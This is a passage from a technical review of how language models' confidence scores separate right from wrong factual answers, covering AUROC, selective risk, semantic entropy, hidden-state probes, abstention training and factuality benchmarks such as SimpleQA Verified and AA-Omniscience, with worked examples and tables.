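The distributions are simple enough to check the results by hand. The share of right answers with a score below t is t^1.8, and the share of wrong answers with a score above t is (1 − t)^1.3. A wrong answer with score w therefore outranks a share w^1.8 of the right answers. Averaging this over all wrong answers gives the chance that a pair is in the wrong order:

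AUROC = 1 − 1.3 × ∫ w^1.8 (1 − w)^0.3 dw = 1 − 0.287 = 0.713,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This matches the 0.71 that Yona and colleagues report, which they consider typical of published results.

Now suppose the model must cut its errors from 25% of all questions to 5%. It has to set its threshold so that

0.25 × (1 − t)^1.3 = 0.05,

which gives t = 0.710. The share of right answers below this threshold is 0.710^1.8 = 0.54, so the model loses 54% of them. Yona and colleagues report 52% from their simulation. The small difference probably comes from random sampling and from the way isotonic regression groups the scores.

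Without a threshold, this model gets 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong. With the threshold, it gets about 35 right and 5 wrong, and declines 60. Among answers exactly at the threshold, right ones outnumber wrong ones by about 4.6 to 1, which corresponds to a calibrated confidence of 82%, so the model has to decline answers that are 80% likely to be right to meet its target.

Better discrimination reduces the share of right answers lost. Yona and colleagues put this share at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85 and below 5% for an AUROC of 0.95 or more. One way to get an AUROC of 0.85 is to keep the wrong answers' scores unchanged and draw the right answers' scores from Beta(3.7, 1). The share lost is then 0.710^3.7, or 28%, which matches the paper. For an AUROC of 0.95, Beta(10.1, 1) gives a loss of about 3%.

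The simulation shows what would be lost with this kind of overlap. Yona and colleagues conjecture that real models can't avoid the overlap, but the simulation can't show this because its distributions are assumptions.

### Two meanings of 5%

In that simulation, "5% errors" means that the model answers 5% of all questions wrongly. It answers only about 40% of the questions, so 12.7% of the answers it gives are wrong.

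In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish selective risk, the share of a system's answers that are wrong, from generalised risk, the share of all the questions it receives that it answers wrongly. They consider selective risk useful for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, and generalised risk more suitable for comparing whole systems. Selective risk also suits someone who asks a model for Mohammed Racim's birthday, because the number of other questions the model declined does not matter to them.

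If at most 5% of the answers given may be wrong, the threshold has to satisfy

0.25 × (1 − t)^1.3 / [0.25 × (1 − t)^1.3 + 0.75 × (1 − t^1.8)] = 0.05.

The solution is t = 0.985, and the model loses 0.985^1.8, or about 97%, of its right answers. Out of 10,000 questions it answers only 209, getting 199 right and 10 wrong. Without a threshold it would get 7,500 right.

The same calculation for the other two AUROC values shows how much the wording of the target matters:

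| AUROC | Right answers lost if errors are 5% of all questions | Right answers lost if errors are 5% of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 54% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 28% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the last column, particularly the 97%, are less reliable because they depend on the answers with the highest scores. The assumed distributions put a few wrong answers among the right answers that score close to 1, but a real model might have more or fewer errors there.

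Faulty test questions can also have a large effect on results among the most confident answers. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of two confidence-scoring methods for image classification and found that the images were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Factual tests have the same weakness. Around 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so even a model with perfect knowledge could use up more than half of a 5% error allowance on them.

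### Limits of AUROC

AUROC averages over every threshold, including those that nobody would use. Suppose models D and E each answer 100 questions, get 75 right and are perfectly calibrated:

| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100% | 45 | 0 |
| D | 55% | 30 | 25 |
| E | 88% | 75 | 10 |
| E | 0% | 0 | 15 |

Both have an AUROC of 0.80. D can identify 45 answers that are certainly right, so it can give only those and make no errors. E can identify 15 that are certainly wrong and decline them without losing any right answers. To drop 15 errors, D would have to decline some of its doubtful answers at random, and would lose about 18 right ones. But after E drops those 15 errors, about 12% of the answers it gives will be wrong, however many more it declines. D is much more useful to someone who can't tolerate errors, and E to someone who only wants to get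 rid of the worst guesses.

AUROC also does not depend on accuracy. If the two score distributions in the simulation belonged to a model that was wrong on 45% of questions instead of 25%, its AUROC would still be 0.71. But to cut its errors to 5% of all questions, it would have to withhold 69% of its right answers instead of 54%.

Traub and colleagues propose a measure that includes both. They start with the most confident answer, add the others one by one, and average the share of errors among all questions along the way. When every error counts equally, the result is

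(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

Lower scores are better. A model that is 90% accurate with an AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.032, while one that is 40% accurate with an AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.216. The score accounts for accuracy, which AUROC leaves out, but D and E would still tie because the formula uses only accuracy and AUROC, so only the curve itself shows how they differ.

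Another difficulty is that mixing easy and hard questions can raise AUROC. Model B could have scored 0.81 even if its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones on the same topic. Suppose it got 45 of 50 questions right about capital cities and 15 of 50 right about college basketball. A program that only recognised the topic could assign 90% confidence to every answer in the first group and 30% to every answer in the second. Its AUROC would be 0.81 overall but 0.5 within either group.

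Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of the reported success in predicting models' errors comes from cues in the question itself. One cue is the question's subject. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, was close to 0 or 100% in many subjects. The form of a question can also help predict whether the answer is right, since a guess between two options is right at least half the time. Incomplete answer keys can make errors predictable too. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers are marked wrong, and a predictor can learn to expect errors on questions of that kind.

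Seo and colleagues estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract this from its total performance. They treat the remainder as reflecting the model's awareness of its own knowledge, and conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question. Such shortcuts are still useful, since a model that declines every basketball question will avoid many errors. But it will also decline the ones it could have answered, and Seo and colleagues found that predictors relying on such cues often fail when the mix of questions changes.

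AUROC is also hard to compare between models, because each model's score is calculated from its own right and wrong answers. Suppose B learns 30 facts that it used to get wrong with 30% confidence, and now answers them correctly with 90% confidence. It then has 75 right and 5 wrong answers at 90% confidence, and 15 right and 5 wrong at 30%. Its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.67, although it has lost no right answers and made no new errors. The score falls because the errors it corrected were easy to detect, and the remaining ones are harder to tell from right answers. Yet if B answers only when it is 90% confident, it now gives 75 right answers instead of 45, still with 5 errors.

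Fleming and Lau describe a related effect in people, whose measured sensitivity changes with task difficulty. In tasks such as choosing between two options, psychologists can compare a person's sensitivity with the best possible for someone performing at that level. The method doesn't directly fit open factual questions because it relies on a statistical model of how people tell the options apart. A fairer way to compare language models is to plot their trade-off curves on the same questions, or to compare different confidence scores for the same set of answers.

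Estimating AUROC reliably also takes enough right and wrong answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four ways of detecting wrong answers from two small models on 200 TriviaQA questions. One model got 12 right and the other got 5. With 5 right answers, moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes AUROC by 0.2. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. The method that came last for one model came first for the other, but that reversal could be due to chance.

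### Rival answers to the same question

So far, the task has been to use confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones across different questions, with one answer per question. A model can also give several answers to the same question, such as two different birthdays for Mohammed Racim. Choosing between them requires a score that is higher for the right date than for the wrong one.

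Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, show that a confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones very well across different questions, yet be useless for comparing answers to the same question. They imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It gives every answer to an easy question 95% confidence and every answer to a hard one 5%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and if the two types of question are equally common, their AUROC is 0.95. But they can't help the model choose between two answers to the same question, because both have the same score.

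Taubenfeld and colleagues take all pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question and calculate how often the right one has higher confidence. They call this within-question discrimination. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, use a similar measure, within-question AUROC, which is always 50% for a method that gives every answer to a question the same score. Both measures leave out questions on which a model's sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

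Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models from 2024 on four collections of reasoning problems, sampling 30 answers to each problem. They also weighted a vote among the answers by confidence score, and counted how many answers an ordinary majority vote would need to match a weighted vote among ten. The calibration errors below were measured after a simple rescaling.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Answers an ordinary vote needs |
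|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Model writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Probability of judging the answer correct | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated confidence score was the worst at choosing between rival answers and the least useful for voting. The score that was best at choosing ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 62.3% of pairs, but this was enough to cut the number of samples by nearly half. Most of the questions were mathematics and reasoning problems, where a model can look for mistakes in its working. There is less to check when the answer is just a date, so these figures may not apply to factoid questions.

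Confidence scores can be good enough for deciding when to abstain even if they poorly separate right from wrong answers to the same question. When a model gives one answer per question, the scores are only needed to choose which answers to withhold, and separating easy questions from hard ones can be enough for that. Discrimination within questions matters when the model has produced the right answer along with several wrong ones, because a good score could then be used to replace a wrong answer with the right one instead of withholding it.

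## Sources of confidence and how well each one separates

Researchers obtain confidence scores for factual answers in six main ways, which differ in how much access to the model they need and how much extra work they add.

| Source of confidence | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability that the model judges its answer true | Token probabilities | One short query |
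| Stated percentage | Text only | A few more words, or one short query |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Text only | Often ten or more further answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in its simpler form | Further answers, plus comparisons of their meaning |
| Classifier on hidden states | The model's internal numbers, and graded answers for training | Almost none |

Anyone who can query a model can use the methods that need only its text. The others depend on what the developer makes available. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had to leave several methods out of their GPT-4 tests because they couldn't see the model's token probabilities or hidden states.

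### Token probabilities

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. An answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36. Long answers get lower scores just for being long, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical support.

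Token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones poorly in models that reason before answering. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-Open (drawn from Google searches) and SimpleQA Verified. When Qwen's confidence score was the average probability of its answer tokens, the AUROC was 0.636 on TriviaQA and a mean of 0.586 across the other three sets. On those three sets, Qwen answered 26% of questions correctly, and the score's expected calibration error was 0.695. If the score exceeded accuracy at every confidence level, it averaged about 95%.

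A likely reason is that such a model has usually chosen its answer by the end of its reasoning. The probability of the final tokens may then mostly reflect how reliably it copies that choice.

### Asking whether the answer is true

A model can also judge its own answer. The researcher shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the model's raw score (its logit) for "True" is 2 higher than for "False", P(True) is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

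Terven and colleagues used P(True) as the baseline for their answer selector. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.779 on TriviaQA and 0.648 on NQ-Open with Qwen3-14B's reasoning switched off.

When token probabilities aren't available, a researcher can ask the model to judge an answer several times and count how often it replies "True". Wang and colleagues compared this method with using the token probability on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which got 48.0% of their single-answer questions right. Average confidence was almost the same, at 79.3% by counting and 79.2% from the token probability. Some versions of P(True) also show the model several candidate answers, which is meant to help it notice disagreement among them. In this test, showing the candidates raised average confidence to 88.1%, making the model even more overconfident.

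### Stated percentages, before and after answering

The easiest method is to ask a model how confident it is as a percentage, which works with any chatbot. Kale asked for a percentage before and after each answer, and so could also test whether confidence is more informative once the model has answered.

| Model and questions | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, TriviaQA | 0.567 | 0.606 |
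| Claude Sonnet 4.6, TriviaQA | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.4, local questions in Marathi | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local questions in Marathi | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Answering before giving a percentage improved discrimination by about 0.04 to 0.06 in every row. The 95% confidence intervals on TriviaQA are about ±0.05, so neither gain there is conclusive on its own, but the consistent direction suggests a small real effect. The percentage given before answering was close to useless on the local questions, which is a problem for any system that uses it to decide whether to search.

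In mathematics the answer made much more difference. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791, probably because its working gave it something to check.

Kale also had two people classify 200 wrong answers from the trivia, mathematics and logic tests. Average confidence was highest for fabricated facts (83.7% before answering and 75.8% after), lower for knowledge gaps and lowest for reasoning failures. The change in confidence after answering didn't distinguish the types of error, so watching for a sudden drop would not have identified the fabrications. The classification is partly circular, because an error counted as a fabricated fact only if the model stated it confidently, and as a knowledge gap if the model hedged between alternatives.

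Stated percentages can separate right answers from wrong ones better than this. In tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.825 on TriviaQA. AUROC values for different models aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't show that Qwen is better than GPT-5.4 at recognising its errors. Ministral-3-8B got 6% of SimpleQA Verified right, and its stated percentages there had an AUROC of 0.531, barely above chance.

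The results may be weak because the percentage mainly reflects the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain. Xi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumaran, which found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If this explanation holds, converting the percentage to another scale won't turn it into evidence that the answer is right.

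Greater accuracy does not guarantee better-calibrated percentages. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models on medical questions and ranked Gemini 2.5 second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration. The calibration ranking does not show how well each model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and different models may use the same percentage scale differently.

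### Agreement and semantic entropy

Repeated sampling estimates confidence without asking the model to report it. Semantic entropy and the semantic confidence of Nakkiran and colleagues both group the sampled answers by meaning. Semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, while semantic entropy measures how evenly the answers are divided among all the groups.

Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked for Mohammed Racim's date of birth:

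| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| June 24, 1896 | A |
| 24 June 1896 | A |
| He was born on June 24, 1896. | A |
| June 24, 1898 | B |
| May 3, 1896 | C |

If p is the share of samples in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95.

Low entropy means high confidence. Five matching answers would give 0, and five different ones would give ln 5, or 1.61. Counting exact wordings instead of meanings would also give 1.61 in this example, although three of the answers agree. If the two wrong answers had been the same date, the entropy would have fallen to 0.67. The most common answer would still have had a 60% share, so simple agreement would not distinguish the two cases.

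This version counts samples. The full version weights them by their token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

Grouping the answers is the difficult step. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other, and they used a second language model to decide. "1896" doesn't imply "June 24, 1896", so those two answers would go in separate groups. This can produce false alarms. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were acceptable, but the method flagged the answer as unreliable.

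Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 (three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one Mistral) on five sets of questions, for 30 combinations. Four of the sets were factual and the fifth contained arithmetic word problems. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers to calculate the entropy and graded a separate answer sampled at low temperature.

| Source of confidence | Average AUROC |
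|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with graded examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore added about 0.10. The result stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its position in the table may not hold for today's models.

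Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (the right answer) on one attempt and KRAS G12D on another. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so its semantic entropy will be zero. The AUROC of 0.790 covers both kinds of error, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

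Other studies of models from 2023 and 2024 found similar values. According to Yona and colleagues, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions in a study by Savage and colleagues, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies in a study by Kang and colleagues. Yona and colleagues put the usual range for realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85.

Tao and colleagues (2025), cited by Xi and colleagues, compared 80 models and found almost no correlation between the models' ranks on calibration and their ranks on discrimination. They also found that confidence estimates were less reliable on knowledge-heavy tasks than on reasoning tasks such as mathematics.

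### Classifiers on hidden states

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers known as hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that uses one of these lists to estimate whether the answer is right. The usual form is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are weights learned from graded answers. Once trained, a probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per answer, far fewer than the model performs to write a single token.

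The probe in Farquhar and colleagues' tests did worse than semantic entropy, and worse still on question sets that differed from its training data. Xi and colleagues had more success with newer models. They trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state just before the model wrote its final answer, and then applied it unchanged to the other sets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on two of them:

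| Question set | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-Open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |

The probe improved both calibration and discrimination. It also beat the stated percentage in all 24 comparisons (two models, four question sets and three measures). The choice of layer may explain some of the difference from the earlier result. Farquhar and colleagues used the final hidden state, whereas Xi and colleagues used a layer around 60–65% of the way through the model. Xi and colleagues found that probes closer to the output worked less well on new question sets.

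Low calibration error on SimpleQA Verified doesn't show that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe's error there was 0.075 for Qwen3-14B, which got 6.6% of its answers right. Giving every answer 0% confidence would have produced a lower error, 0.066, without identifying any right answers. For Ministral-3-8B, the probe raised AUROC on this set from 0.531 to 0.628, which is still too low to be of much practical use. The probe was weakest on long-tail questions, where a good confidence score would be most useful.

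The probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave about the same accuracy as a majority vote.

The probe also missed consistent errors. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe's average confidence was 0.67, and the averages for the other sources ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. In this test, probes did not overcome the main weakness of semantic entropy.

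### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

Users of commercial models can't run a probe because they don't have access to the hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe to train the model to state better confidence percentages. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own edited output.

They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, each containing some reasoning, an answer and a percentage. They replaced the percentages, both at the end and within the reasoning, with the probe's scores but kept the answers, including the wrong ones. A second language model then checked that the wording still suited the new number. They trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these edited responses.

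Qwen3-14B was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with 85% confidence, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave 0.665, so the training example kept York as the answer and lowered the confidence to 66%. That is better, though still too high for a wrong answer.

| Qwen3-14B's stated percentages | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
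|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| After training on its original percentages | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| After training on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| After training on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Training on probe scores improved both calibration and discrimination. Rescaling gave better calibration on TriviaQA but not on the other datasets, and it did not change discrimination. The model trained on its original percentages hardly improved, so the gain came from the probe scores rather than the extra training.

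The probe's scores made better training data than the share of right answers, which is surprising because that share was a more accurate estimate of how often the model would get each question right. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the order of one set of scores with the values of the other. The probe's order with the shares' values gave a calibration error of 0.145 on the new question sets. The shares' order with the probe's values gave 0.233, which was no improvement. Better calibration on unfamiliar questions therefore came mainly from better ranking of the training examples.

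Their explanation is that the model can learn a general rule for reproducing the probe's order because that order comes from the model's own hidden states. The share of right answers also varies for reasons that the hidden states don't reflect, and the model can only memorise those variations one question at a time. The evidence is indirect, but the trained models did fit the probe's order more closely.

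Averaging the probe's scores over all 20 responses to a question, instead of scoring each response separately, slightly reduced the calibration error on the other sets, from 0.113 to 0.099. This makes sense if the probe detects differences between questions better than differences between answers to the same question.

Another method, ConfTuner, trains the final percentage directly to reduce its Brier score. It had the better AUROC on those sets, 0.815, but its calibration error was 0.125. When a ConfTuner response gave a percentage both in its reasoning and at the end, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the self-distilled model.

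An AUROC of 0.93 is above the usual range that Yona and colleagues give, and close to the level at which their simulated model lost few right answers by abstaining. But Xi and colleagues got the 0.93 on the same set of questions they used for training. The average on the other sets was 0.78, which is typical of older methods. The gains also may not carry over to models much larger than the 14 billion parameters tested.

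### Comparing true and false versions of a prompt

A token probability reflects many things besides whether a statement is true, such as how common its words are. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tried to remove these influences by subtraction. They calculated how likely a model was to write a statement after a prompt describing factual statements, and how likely it was to write the same statement after a prompt describing false ones. Their confidence score is

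σ(log q₁ − log q₀ + log prior odds),

where q₁ and q₀ are the two likelihoods. The prior odds are the odds that a statement is true before the model looks at it, and are even if half the statements are true.

For example, if the average log-likelihood per token is −2.0 after the factual prompt and −2.3 after the false one, the difference is 0.3 and the confidence is 57%. A rare name might lower both figures by 0.5 without changing the difference. The method requires no training, but it needs token probabilities for text that the researcher supplies. It also takes ten calculations per statement, because Srey and colleagues averaged over five pairs of prompts.

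The method was tested on nearly 49,000 true and false statements in eight languages, using 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its average calibration error was 0.115, compared with 0.129 for the next best method. Its average AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.689, slightly below the 0.694 for a version of P(True).

Even the calibration gain is smaller than it seems. Srey and colleagues report that a simpler likelihood score had lower calibration error in six of the eight languages. The new method had lower average error because of Hindi and Thai, where its error was about 0.06. Its AUROC in those languages was only 0.58 and 0.60, and its Brier score was close to 0.25, the same as assigning 50% to every statement. About half the statements were true, so scores close to 50% looked calibrated but did little to separate true statements from false ones.

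The method is also sensitive to the balance of true and false statements. Calibration error rose to about 0.4 at the extremes when the share of false statements varied from 10% to 90%. Correcting the prior odds reduced the error to as little as 0.04, but this requires knowing what share of a model's claims are true, which users rarely do. The correction left AUROC unchanged.

The subtraction does improve AUROC over either likelihood alone, which gave 0.63 and 0.60. Converting the difference into a probability then lowered the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.115 without affecting AUROC.

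Srey and colleagues also trained small models to give translated statements the same difference in log-likelihood as the English originals. For Qwen-3.5-4B, this improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.570 to 0.705 in Hindi and from 0.850 to 0.874 in German, without requiring anyone to label statements in those languages. But all these tests used ready-made statements, and the results may not hold for answers a model generates itself, since its own errors are likely to be ones to which it assigns a high probability.

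### Learning to abstain or selecting answers

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of acting on confidence with Qwen3-14B. They either trained the model by reinforcement learning to answer or write "IDK", or left it unchanged and used their trained selector.

The selector discriminated better than P(True) and, on TriviaQA, also gave better probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.852 on TriviaQA, against 0.779 for P(True), and 0.787 on NQ-Open, against 0.648. Brier scores fell from 0.189 to 0.154 on TriviaQA and from 0.237 to 0.172 on NQ-Open. Rescaling P(True) with the same 8,000 graded answers left its TriviaQA AUROC at 0.779.

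Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious. When told how heavily an error would be penalised, the original model answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. The four trained versions answered between 27.5% and 46.3%, and got between 22.1% and 31.0% of those wrong. But on a score that rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, all four did worse than hiding answers with a low P(True). Terven and colleagues found no reliable difference between the reward designs they tested, and results varied considerably between training runs. The trained versions produced no confidence score, so their discrimination can't be compared directly with the selector's.

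Part of the difficulty may be that this kind of training takes several responses to the same question (eight here) and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all eight are attempted answers, a heavier penalty for answering lowers every score equally, so their scores relative to the average don't change. The size of the penalty affects training only if at least one response is "IDK". The experiment used only one model and 504 training questions per run, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

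The NQ-Open results show why a system needs calibration as well as discrimination. The selector ranked answers on NQ-Open about as well as P(True) did on TriviaQA, but 33.8% of the answers it rated more than 85% likely to be right were wrong. The team had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA, where the model gets more questions right, and they were too high on NQ-Open. Strict grading accounts for some of these errors, since a partial review found 19 acceptable answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Even after those were corrected, the system scored no higher than it would have by declining every question.

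### Reasoning before answering

Studies seem to conflict on how reasoning before answering affects a model's confidence. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Yoon and colleagues and by Podolak and Verma, as finding that reasoning models express their confidence better. They also cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which reasoning increased hallucination or made models less likely to abstain when they should.

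Both can be true, because confidence can become more informative while the number of wrong answers rises. Consider an invented model that answers 100 questions with and without reasoning:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 40 | 0 |
| Right | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Stated confidence | 90% for all 60 answers | 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 20% for the other 50 (10 right) |
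| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.85 |

With reasoning, the model gives more than twice as many wrong answers, because it answers even when its confidence is low. But it is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better. If it withheld the 50 answers with 20% confidence, it would give 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which is more right and fewer wrong than the version without reasoning.

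Reasoning can also add right answers, as it does in this example. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning substantially reduced the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall. A study therefore has to count right answers to detect this benefit, as well as wrong answers to detect the extra errors, which measuring confidence alone would not reveal.

However, the improvement in confidence may be modest. Xi et al., citing Yoon et al. and Tao et al., conclude that reasoning reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. In their own tests, both reasoning models were greatly overconfident on every question set except TriviaQA, where they were less so. On SimpleQA Verified, Qwen3-14B's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.661.

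Reasoning can make a model more confident in its mistakes. Kale found that on logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC fell from 0.767 before it worked through the problem to 0.695 afterwards, and its calibration worsened. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident on difficult clinical problems, even when the researchers measured confidence by agreement between samples. If a model makes the same faulty inference every time, its samples will agree on the wrong answer.

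Those tasks depend on long chains of inference, which a question about a birthday doesn't require. The most direct test for factoid questions would be to run one model with and without reasoning on the same questions, and report its right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and AUROC together. If reasoning raised both AUROC and the number of errors, the model's confidence would be better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the model would not be using it to abstain when it should.

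## What frontier models do when they do not know

Outsiders usually can't examine a frontier model's hidden states, but they can count how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer. Most of these counts for questions answered without tools come from three benchmarks: SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience.

### The three benchmarks

The questions about Mohammed Racim and Matija Radović come from SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues at Google cut it down from the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA, partly because the original was repetitive. For example, 119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all the answers were dates.

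| Reason for removing questions | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original set | 4,326 |
| Another question cited the same web page | 3,095 |
| Another question was very similar | 2,664 |
| A cited website restricts AI developers' use of its pages | 1,855 |
| Too many questions had the same topic or type of answer | 1,218 |
| Sources disagreed about the answer | 1,073 |
| Leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

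When choosing between similar questions, the team preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

FACTS Parametric is the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that tests memory. It has 2,104 questions, half of them private, on subjects that many people ask about. Some look like search queries, such as "triphosgene boiling point". The team kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer without search. Three people then checked each question and answer.

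AA-Omniscience is a set of questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system using GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. They were meant to ask for facts that only an expert would know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton).

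Models tested on AA-Omniscience are instructed to give just the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The results therefore show how often models answer wrongly even when explicitly invited to abstain.

### F1, net score and hallucination rate

SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric both report F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. It simplifies to

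F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + questions answered).

Artificial Analysis reports a net score, which it first called the Omniscience Index:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

This runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a full point for each wrong answer, a much heavier penalty than F1 imposes. Artificial Analysis also reports

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + unanswered questions).

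A partly right answer is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" for the heating value of coal coke. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. These four invented models each face 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | F1 | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
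| K | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 33% |
| L | 70 | 20 | 10 | 74 | 50 | 67% |
| M | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 90 | 100% |
| N | 10 | 25 | 65 | 15 | −15 | 28% |

M makes the fewest errors but has the highest hallucination rate because it never declines. N has the lowest rate, although it makes the most errors. L could be a later version of K that has learned the answers to 30 questions it used to decline. L makes no new errors, but its hallucination rate is twice as high because the same errors are a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right.

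A low rate can also be a sign that a model knows very little. The September 5, 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

### The starting point in 2025

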